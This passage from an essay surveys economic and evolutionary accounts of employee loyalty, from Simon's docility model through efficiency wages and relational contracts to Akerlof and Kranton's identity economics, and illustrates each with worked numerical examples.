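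Simon's model also implies that if d exceeds c, altruists multiply until no selfish people are left, and no workplace looks like that. Secchi (2005), in *Altruism and Selfish Behavior. The Docility Model Revisited*, criticised the model for following a kind of social Darwinism and for assuming that the selfish die out. His alternative drops the neo-Darwinian framework but keeps docility as the basis of social interaction, and it allows selfish individuals to persist.

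Secchi and Bardone (2009), in *Super-docility in organizations*, suggested that docile people modify information before passing it on, rather than simply absorbing what they hear. In their simulation of an organisation under standard conditions, individuals of above-average docility remained below 20% of the workforce. Although this result comes from a simulated firm rather than real employees, it suggests that the very docile are a minority, which is more believable than the mixture in Simon's model.

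### Relatives, groups and conformists

Biologists had other explanations of altruism, and the best known is kinship. Hamilton's rule holds that altruism can evolve when the benefit to others, multiplied by their relatedness to the altruist, exceeds the cost to the altruist. AlphaGalileo's *The science of sacrifice* explains the rule in plain terms and notes that scientists still dispute how general it is. With a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.2, the rule favours helping a full sibling (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3) but not a cousin (0.125 × 0.6 = 0.075). Kinship therefore does little to explain loyalty among thousands of unrelated employees.

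Group selection relies on competition between groups. If the model without docility is applied to 200 people in two equal groups, one with 80 altruists and the other with 20, the altruists' share falls in the next generation from 80% to 78.6% in the first group and from 20% to 18.5% in the second. But the first group has 232 children and the second only 208, so altruists rise from 50% to 50.2% of the whole population. Henrich's (2003) *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation* shows that kinship, reciprocity and group selection all depend on altruists being more likely than other people to have altruists around them. In the example, altruists live in groups that are on average 68% altruistic, and selfish people in groups that are 32% altruistic. The difference of 0.36 takes the place of relatedness in Hamilton's rule. Multiplied by the benefit of 0.6,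 it gives 0.216, just above the cost of 0.2.

Migration soon erases such differences. Henrich starts with one group entirely of altruists and another entirely of egoists, and lets them exchange 5% of their members each generation. After about 40 generations, the genetic variation between the groups has become variation within them. Bergstrom (2002) proves what he calls the iron rule of selfishness in *Evolution of Social Behavior*: if groups form at random and their founders face a Prisoner's Dilemma, only cheats remain in the long run.

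Simon's altruists survive in a single mixed population without breaking the iron rule. A docile person who accepts the whole bundle of lessons gains d − c whatever other people do, so she isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma. One could fairly object that docility then benefits her and is not a sacrifice. Simon replied that people don't choose to be docile, and that if they did, one might indeed call the altruism that comes with it "enlightened selfishness".

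The account closest to Simon's is conformist transmission, people's tendency to copy what most of those around them do. It keeps groups different despite migration, because newcomers and their children adopt local customs, while children get their genes only from their parents. Groups with cooperative customs can then outgrow or replace others. Gintis simulated a process of this kind with 256 groups of 100 people, in which a tenth of the people started as altruists and some groups started with costly norms that harmed the group. In each round, about 5% of people moved to a neighbouring group and dropped any altruistic norm they had. By the end, more than 85% of people were altruists and no group kept a harmful norm.

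Simon considered his mechanism simpler than conformism because it works in a uniform environment and does not depend on how common a behaviour is. He also argued that if people differ in how much they conform, selection will favour those who reject costly customs until the customs disappear. But the same objection applies to his own model, since selection would also favour people who screen out costly customs, so the argument does not favour docility over conformism. Henrich has more direct evidence for conformism. In experiments, people imitate others more as a task gets harder and the money at stake rises, even when nobody will know what they did, and they copy the majority even against their own interest.

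Experimenters have also seen costly customs pass between groups. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had successive groups of ten undergraduates play an anonymous game in which members could pay to punish free riders. In one experiment each group heard the written advice of the group before it, and later groups became better at punishing together. This shows that people pass on a costly practice by teaching it. It is weaker evidence of altruism, because each group played ten rounds and a punisher could hope to gain from better behaviour in the later ones.

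### Children and unpaid hours

All these models measure fitness by number of children, and Simon warned readers not to confuse altruism in this sense with everyday altruism. The clerk who gives up her Friday evening loses something worth $100 to her, but she will probably have just as many children. If so, c is zero and natural selection does not act against her sacrifice. Simon observed that if wealth and power have little to do with how many children people have, the evolutionary argument that people must be selfish about money is correspondingly weak. People could then be generous to any degree without being altruistic in the genetic sense.

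So the model counters the claim that evolution rules loyalty out, but it doesn't establish that any employee is loyal. Simon wrote that it doesn't predict that people will neglect their economic interests in most of their everyday behaviour. He suggested that docility might explain voting, charity, volunteering and employees' loyalty to their organisations, but acknowledged that other motives could contribute, since some people volunteer to make useful acquaintances.

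Docility does not favour loyalty over ambition, because docile people's goals depend on what those around them teach and reward. Simon suggested that a society which benefits from people seeking wealth or power could teach those goals as proper behaviour. A firm might do the same, and its most docile recruits would then chase bonuses hardest.

There also seem to be limits to what anyone can teach. Simon recalled that the Soviet Union and the People's Republic of China tried to create a "new man" but eventually acknowledged that people were still concerned with their own welfare and that of their families. Gintis makes a similar point about the principle that people should contribute according to their ability and take according to their needs. No society based on it has lasted long, and he suggests that such a norm cannot survive because people gain too much by breaking it.

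## How self-interest alone could produce loyal behaviour

Even if loyalty is compatible with natural selection, employers may not need it. Since the 1970s economists have described several ways in which narrowly self-interested people could come to work carefully and cooperatively. Nearly all of these depend on somebody noticing what the employee does, whether a supervisor, another employer or a colleague who will remember it.

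### Bonuses and supervisors

Rebitzer and Taylor (2010), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motives*, set out the simplest model. The employer cannot see how hard an employee works, only a result that depends partly on luck, and pays a bonus if the result passes a threshold. A selfish employee works until the burden of one more hour equals what it adds to her expected bonus. Suppose she would give up $20 to avoid an extra hour, and that hour raises her chance of the bonus by 2 percentage points. A bonus of $1,000 is then just enough to make her work it, since 0.02 × $1,000 = $20. If luck matters more and the hour adds only half a percentage point, the bonus has to be $4,000. The employer offsets the bonus with a lower base salary, and so can get the right amount of effort from a selfish person even with a poor measure.

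Bonuses of this kind need a result that can be credited to one person, and Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz pointed out in 1972 that much work produces no such result. When two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together, nobody can tell from the weight loaded how hard each of them lifted. Alchian and Demsetz proposed a monitor who watches the men, sets their pay and can replace them. The monitor keeps whatever is left after everyone else is paid, which gives her a reason not to slack. The two economists still allowed that a team with real loyalty would be more efficient, but thought it was difficult to create that loyalty economically.

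Alchian and Demsetz also denied that an employer has any special authority. They compared telling a secretary which letter to type to telling a grocer which tin to sell you, and said that either side can walk away. Klein (2006), in *Coase and Simon Got It Right, Alchian and Demsetz Got It Wrong*, objects that this is true only if contracts are complete. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, whoever owns the firm's assets decides what to do.

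In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström showed that a team without a monitor cannot get the right effort from everyone if it shares out all it earns, however it divides the money. It can if its members agree to forfeit the money when earnings fall short of a target. Suppose each of five people can put in $100 worth of effort to add $300 to their joint earnings. Under equal shares, each person gets back only $60 from their own effort, so nobody works. Now suppose they agree that an outsider takes everything if earnings fall short of the full $1,500. If the other four work, the fifth gets $300 − $100 = $200 by working and nothing otherwise, so she works too.

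This removes the free-rider problem in theory, but the scheme is fragile. If one member slacks, the others might as well slack too, since the money is already lost. The outsider does best when the team fails and so has a reason to make it fail. In a large group, honest mistakes alone would almost always cause failure. If each of 10,000 employees has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a mistake, they will all succeed together about once in 22,000 attempts.

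Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks in 1991. Suppose the billing clerk divides her day between processing invoices, which the computer counts, and checking them, which leaves no record. If she is paid anything per invoice, she will process invoices all day. On a flat salary she has no reason to prefer either task, and may as well split her time the way her manager asks. The model explains why so many people work for flat salaries, which might otherwise look like evidence against the economists' view of motivation. But it assumes that people don't mind working up to a point, because someone who disliked every hour would do nothing for a flat salary. That assumption is reasonable for a clerk during office hours, but the model doesn't explain why she would stay late on a Friday.

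### Jobs worth keeping and names worth having

An employer who cannot measure results can still dismiss the people she catches shirking, and the threat works if the job is better than their alternatives. Economists call pay set above the going rate for this reason an efficiency wage. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz published a model of this in 1984. In a version of it, suppose that doing the job properly costs an employee $200 a month in effort, that her next best option is worth $3,000 a month, and that her manager has a 10% chance each month of catching her if she shirks. Suppose also that the employee gives next month's money 95% of the weight of this month's. She will work properly only if her wage is at least about $3,305, made up of $3,000 to match the alternative, $200 for the effort and a premium of $105 that she would lose if dismissed.

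The premium is e(1 − d)/(dq), where e is the cost of effort, d the weight on the next month and q the chance of detection. If q falls to 2%, the premium rises to about $526. If q is zero, no wage is high enough to make effort worthwhile. The threat of dismissal also deters neglect better than it encourages extra work, because a manager can hardly dismiss the clerk for not repairing a fault that nobody else knows about.

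George Akerlof had proposed a different explanation in 1982, that employers pay generously because employees treat the pay as a gift and repay it with effort. Well-paid people work hard under either explanation, so the link between pay and effort does not by itself show whether they fear losing their jobs or feel grateful for them.

Employees may also work hard to impress other employers. In Holmström's model of career concerns, employers judge a person's ability from her past results, which also reflect her effort and luck. Suppose that ability varies among newcomers as much as luck does from year to year, and that a person's pay each year equals what employers then expect her to produce. An extra $1 of output in her first year raises her pay by 50 cents in the second year, 33 cents in the third, and so on, as employers have more results to judge her by. Over a 40-year career, ignoring interest,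 that adds up to about $3.28. An extra $1 of output in her thirtieth year earns her only 28 cents, and in her fortieth nothing. Employers expect newcomers to make this extra effort and allow for it when judging them, so a newcomer who relaxed would look less able than she is.

This could explain much of the apparent devotion among the young and ambitious. Rebitzer and Taylor describe a related "rat race", in which people work excessive hours to signal a willingness to work hard that employers can't observe directly. Both explanations fit work that looks impressive from outside better than they fit work like repairing an invoice template.

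### Understandings that enforce themselves

A court can enforce a promise only if it can tell whether someone has kept it. Two people who work together often know whether a promise has been kept even when they can't prove it, and they can act on what they know. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) write in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* that firms are "riddled with relational contracts" about pay, promotion and who does what.

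Suppose an employee could gain g today by shirking, and that her employer would then withdraw his goodwill for good, which would cost her L in every later period. Let d be the weight she puts on the next period compared with this one. The first loss counts as dL today, the second as d²L, and so on, and the series dL + d²L + d³L + … adds up to L × d/(1 − d). She keeps the understanding if

g ≤ L × d/(1 − d).

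With g = $100 and L = $20, she cooperates only if d/(1 − d) is at least 5, so d must be at least 0.83. If she gives next month a weight of 0.95 and is certain to stay, the future loss is worth $380 to her and she cooperates. If there is a 15% chance each month that she will leave, the weight falls to 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81, the loss is worth about $84, and she shirks.

Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, state the same condition in terms of an interest rate r, which must be below the loss per period divided by the immediate gain, here 20%. They count status, autonomy and "feelings of belonging" as payoffs, along with money. This makes the condition easier to meet, but feelings of belonging are close to the attachment that the model was supposed to replace. A relational contract with such payoffs therefore no longer shows that narrow self-interest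 is enough.

When others may not see what someone does, the future loss in the condition must be multiplied by q, the chance that they find out. Even if that loss were worth $380, the billing clerk would give up $100 worth of her Friday evening only if q were at least about 26%. Her manager will never learn whether she noticed the fault, so for her q is zero.

Employers can also be tempted to break their promises. Baker and his co-authors consider a firm that promises a bonus for work that no court could judge, and could save money by refusing to pay. The promise is credible only if the gap between the largest and smallest bonus does not exceed the present value of what the two sides gain by continuing the relationship rather than taking their best alternative. If continuing is worth $400 a quarter more than the alternative and the interest rate is 5% a quarter, the present value of that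 gain is $400/0.05 = $8,000, and an employee can rely on a promised bonus of $3,000. If the alternative improves and the gain falls to $100 a quarter, its present value is $2,000 and the promise is no longer credible. Better opportunities outside a firm can therefore make an informal agreement inside it break down, even if nobody's character has changed.

Ownership matters for the same reason. An employer who breaks a promise to an employee still owns the work, while an independent supplier can threaten to sell it elsewhere. Simon thought that employees' attachment to a firm could decide whether it makes a part or buys it. Baker and colleagues show that the temptation to break promises can also decide this, even among people with no attachment.

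### Culture as a reputation

In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), Kreps asked what could make a firm trustworthy when the people in it come and go. In his trust game, an employee first decides whether to trust the firm's owner. If she does not, both get 0. If she trusts him and he honours that trust, both get 1. If he exploits her, he gets 2 and she loses 1. In a single game he would exploit her, so she does not trust him. But suppose he deals with a new employee every year, and each one hears how he treated the last. Exploiting one employee then gains him 1 that year but loses him 1 in every later year, because new employees will not trust him. He does at least as well by honouring their trust if he values each year's payoff at least half as much as the previous year's.

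Kreps's mechanism gives owners a reason to behave well right up to retirement, because they can sell the firm and buyers will pay for a good name. Employees usually have no such asset, since they cannot sell their good standing with colleagues when they leave.

Kreps describes a firm's culture as a simple principle that lets people predict how the firm will treat them when something unforeseen happens. "We don't dismiss people in a bad year" is an example. Employees can seldom judge whether a decision was wise, but they can see whether it followed the principle. The drawback is that managers have to follow the principle even when a different decision would be better, because employees can't distinguish an exception that only managers understand from a betrayal.

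### Hirschman's reluctant leavers

These understandings last only while people expect to go on dealing with one another, so loyalty has a role even among self-interested people. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty delays exit and so gives voice time to work. Hirschman's loyal member stays partly because she expects that she or somebody else can put things right.

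Suppose an employee could earn $300 a month more elsewhere, but believes that six months of pressing for reform has a one-in-four chance of making her present job worth $8,000 more to her than the other one. Staying for those six months costs her $1,800 in lost pay and has an expected gain of $2,000, so self-interest is enough to keep her. If the chance were one in five, the expected gain would be only $1,600, and she would stay only if her attachment to the organisation were worth at least $200 to her. Someone who sees her stay cannot tell whether self-interest alone kept her without knowing what she expected.

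Small attachments of this kind can have large effects. In the earlier example, cutting the monthly chance of leaving from 15% to 10% raises the value of the future loss from $84 to $118, which is enough to keep an otherwise selfish person honest. But attachment can also be too strong. As Hirschman recognised, complaints carry weight partly because the complainer might leave, so managers can safely ignore a member who would never leave.

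### What the calculations ask of people

People with limited rationality might not be able to do what these models require. Foss and Klein (2005), in *The Theory of the Firm and Its Critics*, observe that most formal theory of the firm leaves out bounded rationality, assuming that everyone knows the possible actions and payoffs and is never surprised. They also report Kreps's 1996 objection that contract theorists suppose two parties cannot describe the benefits of working together well enough to put them in a contract, yet can foresee exactly what benefits each type of contract will bring. Kreps accepted that these assumptions could be made consistent but remarked that "not everything that is logically consistent is credulous".

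Weighing the future is probably the smallest of the difficulties. People at work don't compute d/(1 − d), but the rule "don't cheat people you will have to deal with again" usually gives the right answer. Kreps's principles work similarly for events that nobody foresaw, because people need only ask whether a decision fits the principle.

Agreeing on what counts as a breach is harder. Gibbons and Henderson call this the problem of clarity, and think it may be a "heroic assumption" that people know which actions are cooperative, especially at the start of a relationship. The drug company Merck asked its researchers to behave almost as if they were academics, and its staff needed many years to work out what that meant. At the manufacturer Lincoln Electric, much depends on bonuses that managers and workers both consider fair, though no manual could define a fair bonus for a given worker in a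 given year. When one side does something unexpected, the other has to guess whether it was a misunderstanding or a trick. If people stop all cooperation at the first offence, and mistake an honest slip for a breach 5% of the time, cooperation will last only 20 periods on average. Under a more forgiving rule, cooperation survives mistakes better, but people have less to lose by cheating.

The models also allow too many outcomes. If d is high enough for everyone helping to be an equilibrium, nobody helping is one too, since a person who expects no help in return has no reason to give any. So is almost any arrangement in between, such as helping only one's own department. Newcomers can choose among these by copying their colleagues, which is an easy rule, and a well-known founder can establish one by example. But then firms differ in how cooperative they are because of custom, and self-interest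 explains only why the custom lasts. A shared idea of what "we" do here, the cognitive side of identification, could supply the custom without requiring anyone to sacrifice their own interests.

Bounded rationality helped selfish players cooperate in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, but they could also cooperate if each thought the other might be loyal. Kreps, Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson made this argument in 1982, and Brooks cites it in his survey of loyalty. With the earlier payoffs, suppose a selfish player cooperates until the last round and then cheats. Against a loyal partner, one who cooperates until someone cheats him, she earns $32, compared with $14 if she cheats from the start. Against a partner who cheats from the start, she earns $9 instead of $10. Her plan therefore pays if she thinks there is more than a one-in-nineteen chance, about 5%, that her partner is loyal.

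A mostly selfish workforce can cooperate for a long time, but only because its members believe that some people are not selfish. That belief is unlikely to last if it is always false, so it is hard to do without loyalty altogether.

### Opportunism and its critics

Simon rejected opportunism as an explanation of organisations because it leaves out identification. Williamson, who had studied under Simon, thought that any realistic theory needed both opportunism and bounded rationality. Williamson (1985) compares four imaginary worlds in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*. If people could foresee everything, they could write complete contracts, whether or not they were honest. If they had limited foresight but always kept their word, they would need only one general clause promising to disclose what they knew and to cooperate when surprises came. Serious difficulties arise only when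 people cannot foresee everything and some will take advantage of gaps in the contract.

Williamson assumed only that "some individuals are opportunistic some of the time" and that others can't easily identify them in advance. Suppose 2% of employees would each steal $5,000 a year if they could, an average loss of $100 per employee. A control system that costs $50 per employee and prevents four-fifths of the theft reduces the total cost to $50 + $20 = $70. The firm gains by monitoring everyone, even though 98% would not steal. Williamson also thought that cooperatives that rely on members' good intentions are fragile, because a few unprincipled people can exploit the rest unless the group screens or punishes them.

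Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran, two management scholars, argued in 1996 that this reasoning was wrong and dangerous for managers to follow. They accepted that controls reduce the opportunity to cheat, but argued that controls also change what people want. Employees who feel that their managers distrust them become less committed and readier to cheat when they can. Managers who watch everyone never discover who would have behaved well unwatched, so they credit the controls and add more. Managers who follow the theory can thus create the behaviour it assumes. Ghoshal and Moran also thought that firms do more than replace failed markets, because members can come to share a purpose that no market could give them.

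Whether the control system is worth having depends on how much it raises the proportion of would-be thieves. If the proportion rose from 2% to 4%, the total cost would be $50 + $40 = $90, and the system would still save money. Above 5%, it would cost more than it saved. That threshold would be lower if honest employees also stopped doing unrequested work that nobody can monitor, such as repairing an invoice template.

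Williamson replied in the same issue of the journal with a plea for candour about opportunism. His earlier *Opportunism and its Critics* (Williamson, 1993) makes the underlying argument that most people go about their business with little thought of cheating, and that safeguards exist to protect this well-socialised majority from a determined minority. He thought it primitive for a ruler to distrust everyone and cheat first. A wiser one exchanges credible commitments, under which either side loses by breaking its word. He objected to calling the result trust, since people who have calculated that a promise will be kept do not need any. Gibbons and Henderson agree and prefer the term "assurance".

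A defender of Williamson wrote in the 2006 blog post *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?* that Williamson had wanted only to explain contracts, not to make a point about human nature. This answers the complaint that Williamson took a gloomy view of people, but not the complaint about controls. He had worried in 1985 that managers might carry calculation to harmful extremes, and a far-sighted firm could take into account the resentment that supervision causes. But to do so it would need a theory in which supervision affects motives, whereas the argument for safeguards takes the number of opportunists as given. Weber, Foss and Lindenberg (2023), in *The Role of Cognition and Motivation in Understanding Internal Governance*, likewise find that the opportunism assumption leaves out how members' motives vary with the type of hierarchy.

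Critics cannot refute Williamson's theory by pointing out that cheating is rare. Foss and Klein reply that it is rare because firms have chosen arrangements that prevent it. That is a fair point, but it also means that we cannot confirm the theory by observing ordinary business life.

### Conflict without bad faith

Foss and Weber (2016), in *Moving Opportunism to the Back Seat*, keep opportunism in the theory but argue that bounded rationality causes costly conflict on its own. People in different departments learn to see the same project differently. In a drug company, "PC" may mean a placebo control to researchers, a personal computer to technicians and "politically correct" to the personnel department. Two units may also both sincerely believe that a task is theirs. At the *New York Times*, the print circulation and digital units both thought they were in charge of pricing the iPad edition.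 Each side may then wrongly accuse the other of bad faith.

Foss and Weber then argue that different types of hierarchy encourage different conflicts. Firms divided by function, with marketing in one department and engineering in another, should suffer most from misunderstandings, because specialists train and spend their careers among people who think as they do. Firms that organise staff around temporary projects should have fewer misunderstandings, since people get used to working with specialists from other fields, but more disputes over who does what. They support these propositions with reasoning and examples but do not test them.

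*Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist*, an earlier essay, had also argued that contracts fail for several reasons besides bad faith. Lumineau and Verbeke (2016), in *Let's Give Opportunism the Proper Back Seat*, welcomed Foss and Weber's proposal because decades of criticism of Williamson's assumption had produced little to replace it. The proposal brings the theory of the firm closer to Simon's account of attention and shows that even a company of entirely loyal people would need managers and rules. It explains why well-meaning people get in each other's way, but not why they mean well. For example, it doesn't explain why the clerk, who understood the invoice fault, would give up an evening to repair it.

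### Where loyalty and self-interest predict different things

Monitoring, efficiency wages, career concerns and relational contracts all depend on the chance that someone will find out what an employee did. If employees know that the chance is zero, a selfish person should do only what requires no sacrifice, while a loyal person should carry on as before. Adam Smith thought it completely foolish to expect colonial clerks "quite out of sight" of their masters to give up trading on their own account. Behaviour that looks unselfish can also depend on being seen. Fruit pickers on a British farm worked more slowly to protect their colleagues' pay, but only where those colleagues could see them. A fair test of loyalty needs employees who believe that nobody will find out, but many reasonably suspect that somebody might.

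The models also predict that good conduct will fade as a relationship nears its end. In the last period d is zero, so nothing enforces a relational contract, and in the career model effort declines long before retirement. Williamson noted that a firm's reputation protects its workers less once a plant is likely to close, because the firm has less future business to lose. But closures are a poor test of employees' loyalty, because a loyal worker may feel betrayed and stop helping too. Retirement or the end of a fixed-term job is a better test because neither side has betrayed the other, though a pension or the need for a reference can still give a selfish person reason to behave well.

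The third difference appears when an act becomes more valuable to the employer but takes the employee no more effort and brings no more reward. If the billing fault costs the company $50,000 instead of $5,000, a selfish clerk has no more reason to repair it, apart from a few cents of any profit share. A clerk who cares about the company should be more willing to stay and repair it. A clerk who acts from warm glow, the satisfaction of helping whatever the size of the benefit, should be no more willing, so this test also separates two motives that lead to the same behaviour when nobody is watching. The test requires the chance of detection to stay the same, which is difficult in practice because managers tend to look harder for the causes of large losses.

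Rules of thumb complicate all these comparisons. Someone who has learned from years of dealings that helping others benefits her may keep helping on her last day, or when no one can see her, because she doesn't stop to work out that the circumstances have changed. She then behaves like a loyal person for selfish reasons that no longer apply. Her helpfulness should fade as she learns from the new situation, and it should not depend much on which organisation she is helping. A loyal person's helpfulness should last longer, but fall sharply when the benefit goes to another group.

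## Putting loyalty into the model: identity, mission and team reasoning

If some employees would still work carefully on their last day, or where nobody could find out, an economist can keep the idea that people maximise utility and change her account of what gives them utility. Akerlof and Kranton (2005) did this in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations* by adding a worker's sense of who she is to her utility function. Their opening example is West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. On their first day, new cadets strip to their underwear, have their hair cut off, put on uniforms, and repeat a salute and a set sentence to an older cadet until they get both exactly right. Akerlof and Kranton think the Army is trying to change what the cadets want, so that they will feel bad about themselves if they fall short of the ideal of an officer. Standard models leave this out because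 they take preferences as fixed.

### Insiders and outsiders

In their model, a worker's utility is

U = ln y − e + I − t|e* − e|

Her utility rises with the logarithm of her income, y, so an extra dollar matters less to her the more she has, and she dislikes pay that varies with luck. Effort, e, reduces her utility one for one. The last two terms depend on the group she identifies with. I is her satisfaction from belonging to it, e* is the effort that an ideal member would make, and t measures how much it bothers her to depart from that ideal in either direction. An insider identifies with the firm, and her ideal is high effort. An outsider's ideal is to do as little as possible, so she feels worse about herself when she works hard.

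The firm can observe only whether revenue is high or low, not the worker's effort, and it can pay more when revenue is high. Suppose that the worker's disutility of effort is 0.4 for high effort and zero for low effort, that high effort raises the chance of high revenue from 30% to 70%, and that t is 0.5.

Without identity, she works hard only if the extra 0.4 chance of the better pay makes up for the 0.4 utility loss from effort. The logarithms of good and bad pay must then differ by at least 1, so good pay must be about 2.7 times bad pay. An insider who slacks loses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 in self-respect. Before counting pay, working hard therefore leaves her only 0.2 worse off than slacking, so the logarithms need to differ by only 0.5 and good pay must be about 1.65 times bad pay. An outsider loses the same 0.2 by working hard, on top of the 0.4 from effort. Her total loss is 0.6, so the logarithms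 must differ by 1.5 and good pay must be about 4.5 times bad pay.

If I is zero and each of these workers could earn a secure $3,000 a month elsewhere without any effort, the lowest monthly pay that makes them take the job and work hard is as follows.

| Worker | Pay when revenue is low | Pay when revenue is high | Ratio | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | $3,150 | $5,200 | 1.65 | $4,590 |
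| No identity | $2,220 | $6,040 | 2.7 | $4,900 |
| Outsider | $1,910 | $8,570 | 4.5 | $6,570 |

The outsider costs the firm nearly $2,000 a month more than the insider for the same work, partly because she needs compensation for riskier pay and partly because she dislikes what she is doing. The insider gets the satisfaction of belonging, I, whether or not she works hard, so it doesn't make her work harder, but it makes her willing to accept lower pay. If I were 0.1, the firm could cut all her pay by about a tenth.

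Akerlof and Kranton's example of an outsider is Mike, a steelworker whom Studs Terkel interviewed for *Working*. Mike works for the money and because he fears unemployment, but he isn't indifferent to the job. He sometimes puts a small dent in the steel to see whether it will get past, and he often gets into fights in taverns after work because he can't tell his foreman what he thinks of him.

### When identity replaces pay, and when it adds to it

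In the example, identity replaces incentive pay only because there are just two levels of effort. If t rose to 1, slacking would cost the insider as much as working, and the firm could pay her a flat salary. Now suppose a third level costs 0.8 and raises the chance of high revenue by a further 16 percentage points. Without identity, the firm would need a pay ratio of about 12 to get this level, and would probably settle for the middle one at 2.7. For an insider whose ideal is the top level, a ratio of 3.5 is enough, and the firm may think that worth paying. Identity has then increased the difference between good and bad pay. Akerlof and Kranton suggest that this happens at Lincoln Electric, which combines piece rates and large bonuses with an unusual sense of community.

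The example also shows that identity can be useful to a firm even when loyalty is weak. With no bonus at stake, the insider with t = 0.5 loses 0.4 by working hard and only 0.2 by slacking, so she slacks. Her identity still makes her cheaper to motivate, but she would not give up her Friday evening for an invoice template if nobody would ever know. She would do that only if t were above 1. People who say in surveys that they are proud of their company may well have a t of only 0.5.

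A firm might pay to turn outsiders into insiders. A $20,000 training programme that turned the outsider in the table into the insider would pay for itself in about ten months. For a worker who started as neither, it would take more than five years, and most firms would not bother. According to Akerlof and Kranton, the investment is more attractive when identity is cheap to instil, luck has a large effect on results, effort is hard to observe, workers dislike risk, or the organisation needs extra effort at critical moments.

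West Point meets nearly all these conditions. Cadets volunteer, live apart from civilians and often could not afford another college, so few can easily quit. An officer's effort matters most in battle, where superiors have the most trouble observing it. The harsh treatment may also help. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people who have chosen something unpleasant look for a reason for their choice, and a cadet may decide that he must really want to be a soldier.

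Akerlof and Kranton check their identity model against military pay. The model predicts flat pay, and the gaps between military ranks are smaller than those in companies, with rank and pay historically depending mostly on seniority. They acknowledge that the economists Beth Asch and John Warner explain the small gaps differently. The armed forces do not hire senior officers from outside, so they have to offer recruits enough to attract future generals, which narrows the gaps. Flat pay is therefore not strong evidence for the identity model.

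### Supervisors who make outsiders

Akerlof and Kranton also let the firm choose how closely to supervise. A strict supervisor reports on workers to management, so the workers regard the supervisor as one of "them" and become outsiders. A supervisor who does not report on the workers becomes part of their workgroup. The workers then identify with the group, whose ideal lies between the firm's and the outsider's.

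Suppose a strict supervisor's reports are right 90% of the time and the firm bases pay on them. Reports are a better guide to effort than revenue is, so an outsider works hard for a pay ratio of 2.1 instead of 4.5, and her average pay is about $5,580. With a relaxed supervisor and pay based on revenue, the group's ideal might be half of full effort, which gives a 50% chance of high revenue. A ratio of 1.65 is enough to get that effort, and average pay is about $3,780. Strict supervision costs $1,800 more a month, not counting the supervisor's own time, and raises the chance of high revenue by 20 points. The firm gains only if high revenue exceeds low revenue by more than $9,000. Williamson's argument left out Ghoshal and Moran's complaint that controls change what people want, and this example puts a dollar figure on that effect.

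The sociologists Donald Roy and Michael Burawoy happened to work in the same Chicago machine shop at different times, and both wrote about it. Pay depended on output, but the machinists kept their earnings to at most 140% of base pay because they feared managers would cut the rates. They helped one another fool the men who timed the jobs. Plenty of people on the shop floor knew about this, and managers made little effort to find out. At a Western Electric plant in 1931, a group of workers had settled on making two telephone switches a day. When an inspector was strict with them, they sabotaged his work, the norm collapsed and the company had to move him.

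Akerlof and Kranton admit that selfish workers in a long relationship could behave exactly like members of a group with a shared ideal. They prefer the identity explanation because people who worked alongside these men reported that belonging mattered to the men. In the machine shop, reaching the target had become a game that the men wanted to win for its own sake, and pay was partly a way of keeping score.

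### Choosing loyalties

Two decades earlier, Akerlof (1983) had written in *Loyalty filters* about experiences that change people's values. He argued that people have some choice over such experiences, and parents a good deal of choice over their children's, so values are partly a matter of choice, and economists can study that choice like any other. His summary of the argument, *Loyalty filters* (1984), published in a later collection, cites Robert Coles's *Children of Crisis*, which describes sharecroppers, immigrants, mountain families and the wealthy consciously teaching their children values that will help them get by.

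A hypothetical case shows why this matters for loyalty. Jobs handling cash pay $3,000 a year more than other jobs, and employers give them only to graduates of a strict school whose pupils come to find stealing unbearable. The school costs $10,000, so parents who care only about their daughter's income will pay for it if they expect her to spend at least four years in such a job. Once she has the job, she leaves $500 in the till even when she could take it without anyone knowing. Her parents' calculation explains why she became honest but not why she leaves the money, and an employer who assumed that she was weighing gains and risks at the till would waste money on cameras.

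### Choosing a mission

Employers can also look for people who already care. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model organisations such as schools, hospitals and charities, where many people work partly because they believe in what the organisation does. The worker's effort, e, is the probability that her project succeeds, and it costs her e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer and, if she believes in the mission, θ to the worker. The employer also pays her a bonus b for success. She chooses e = b + θ, so believing in the mission raises her effort as much as a bonus of θ would. If her outside options are poor, the employer does best by setting b = (π − θ)/2, or by paying no bonus if she values success more than he does.

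Let a unit be $10,000, and let success be worth $6,000 to a charity, so π = 0.6. A worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of $3,000 and succeeds 30% of the time. A worker who values success at $3,000 gets a bonus of $1,500 and succeeds 45% of the time. In this model a higher bonus always makes either worker try harder, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this comparison that bonuses discourage effort. The charity with the lower bonus does better because it hired someone who shares its aims.

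In Besley and Ghatak's model, workers who can move freely end up with employers whose mission they share. But when pay in business rises, mission-driven employers may have to offer larger bonuses to keep their staff. Workers who chose an employer for its mission also resist changes to that mission. If a new director changed the charity's aims so that success was worth only $1,000 to the worker, the best bonus would rise to $2,500 and the chance of success would fall to 35%. In one of Besley and Ghatak's examples, an employer can commit to a mission before hiring someone with different ideals, and the best mission is halfway between the two sets of ideals.

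This worker is loyal to a cause, like the official in Simon's 1947 chapter who would hand the vaccination programme to any agency that could run it better. Besley and Ghatak assume she has her conviction before she joins, whereas in Simon's account the organisation does much to create it.

Besley and Ghatak (2016), in *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, partly close that gap with a model in which socialisation affects how many workers are motivated. Each firm employs two people and produces nothing unless both make an effort. Some workers are selfish, and others get satisfaction from effort itself. Even a selfish worker has reason to care who works with her, because her effort is wasted if her partner slacks.

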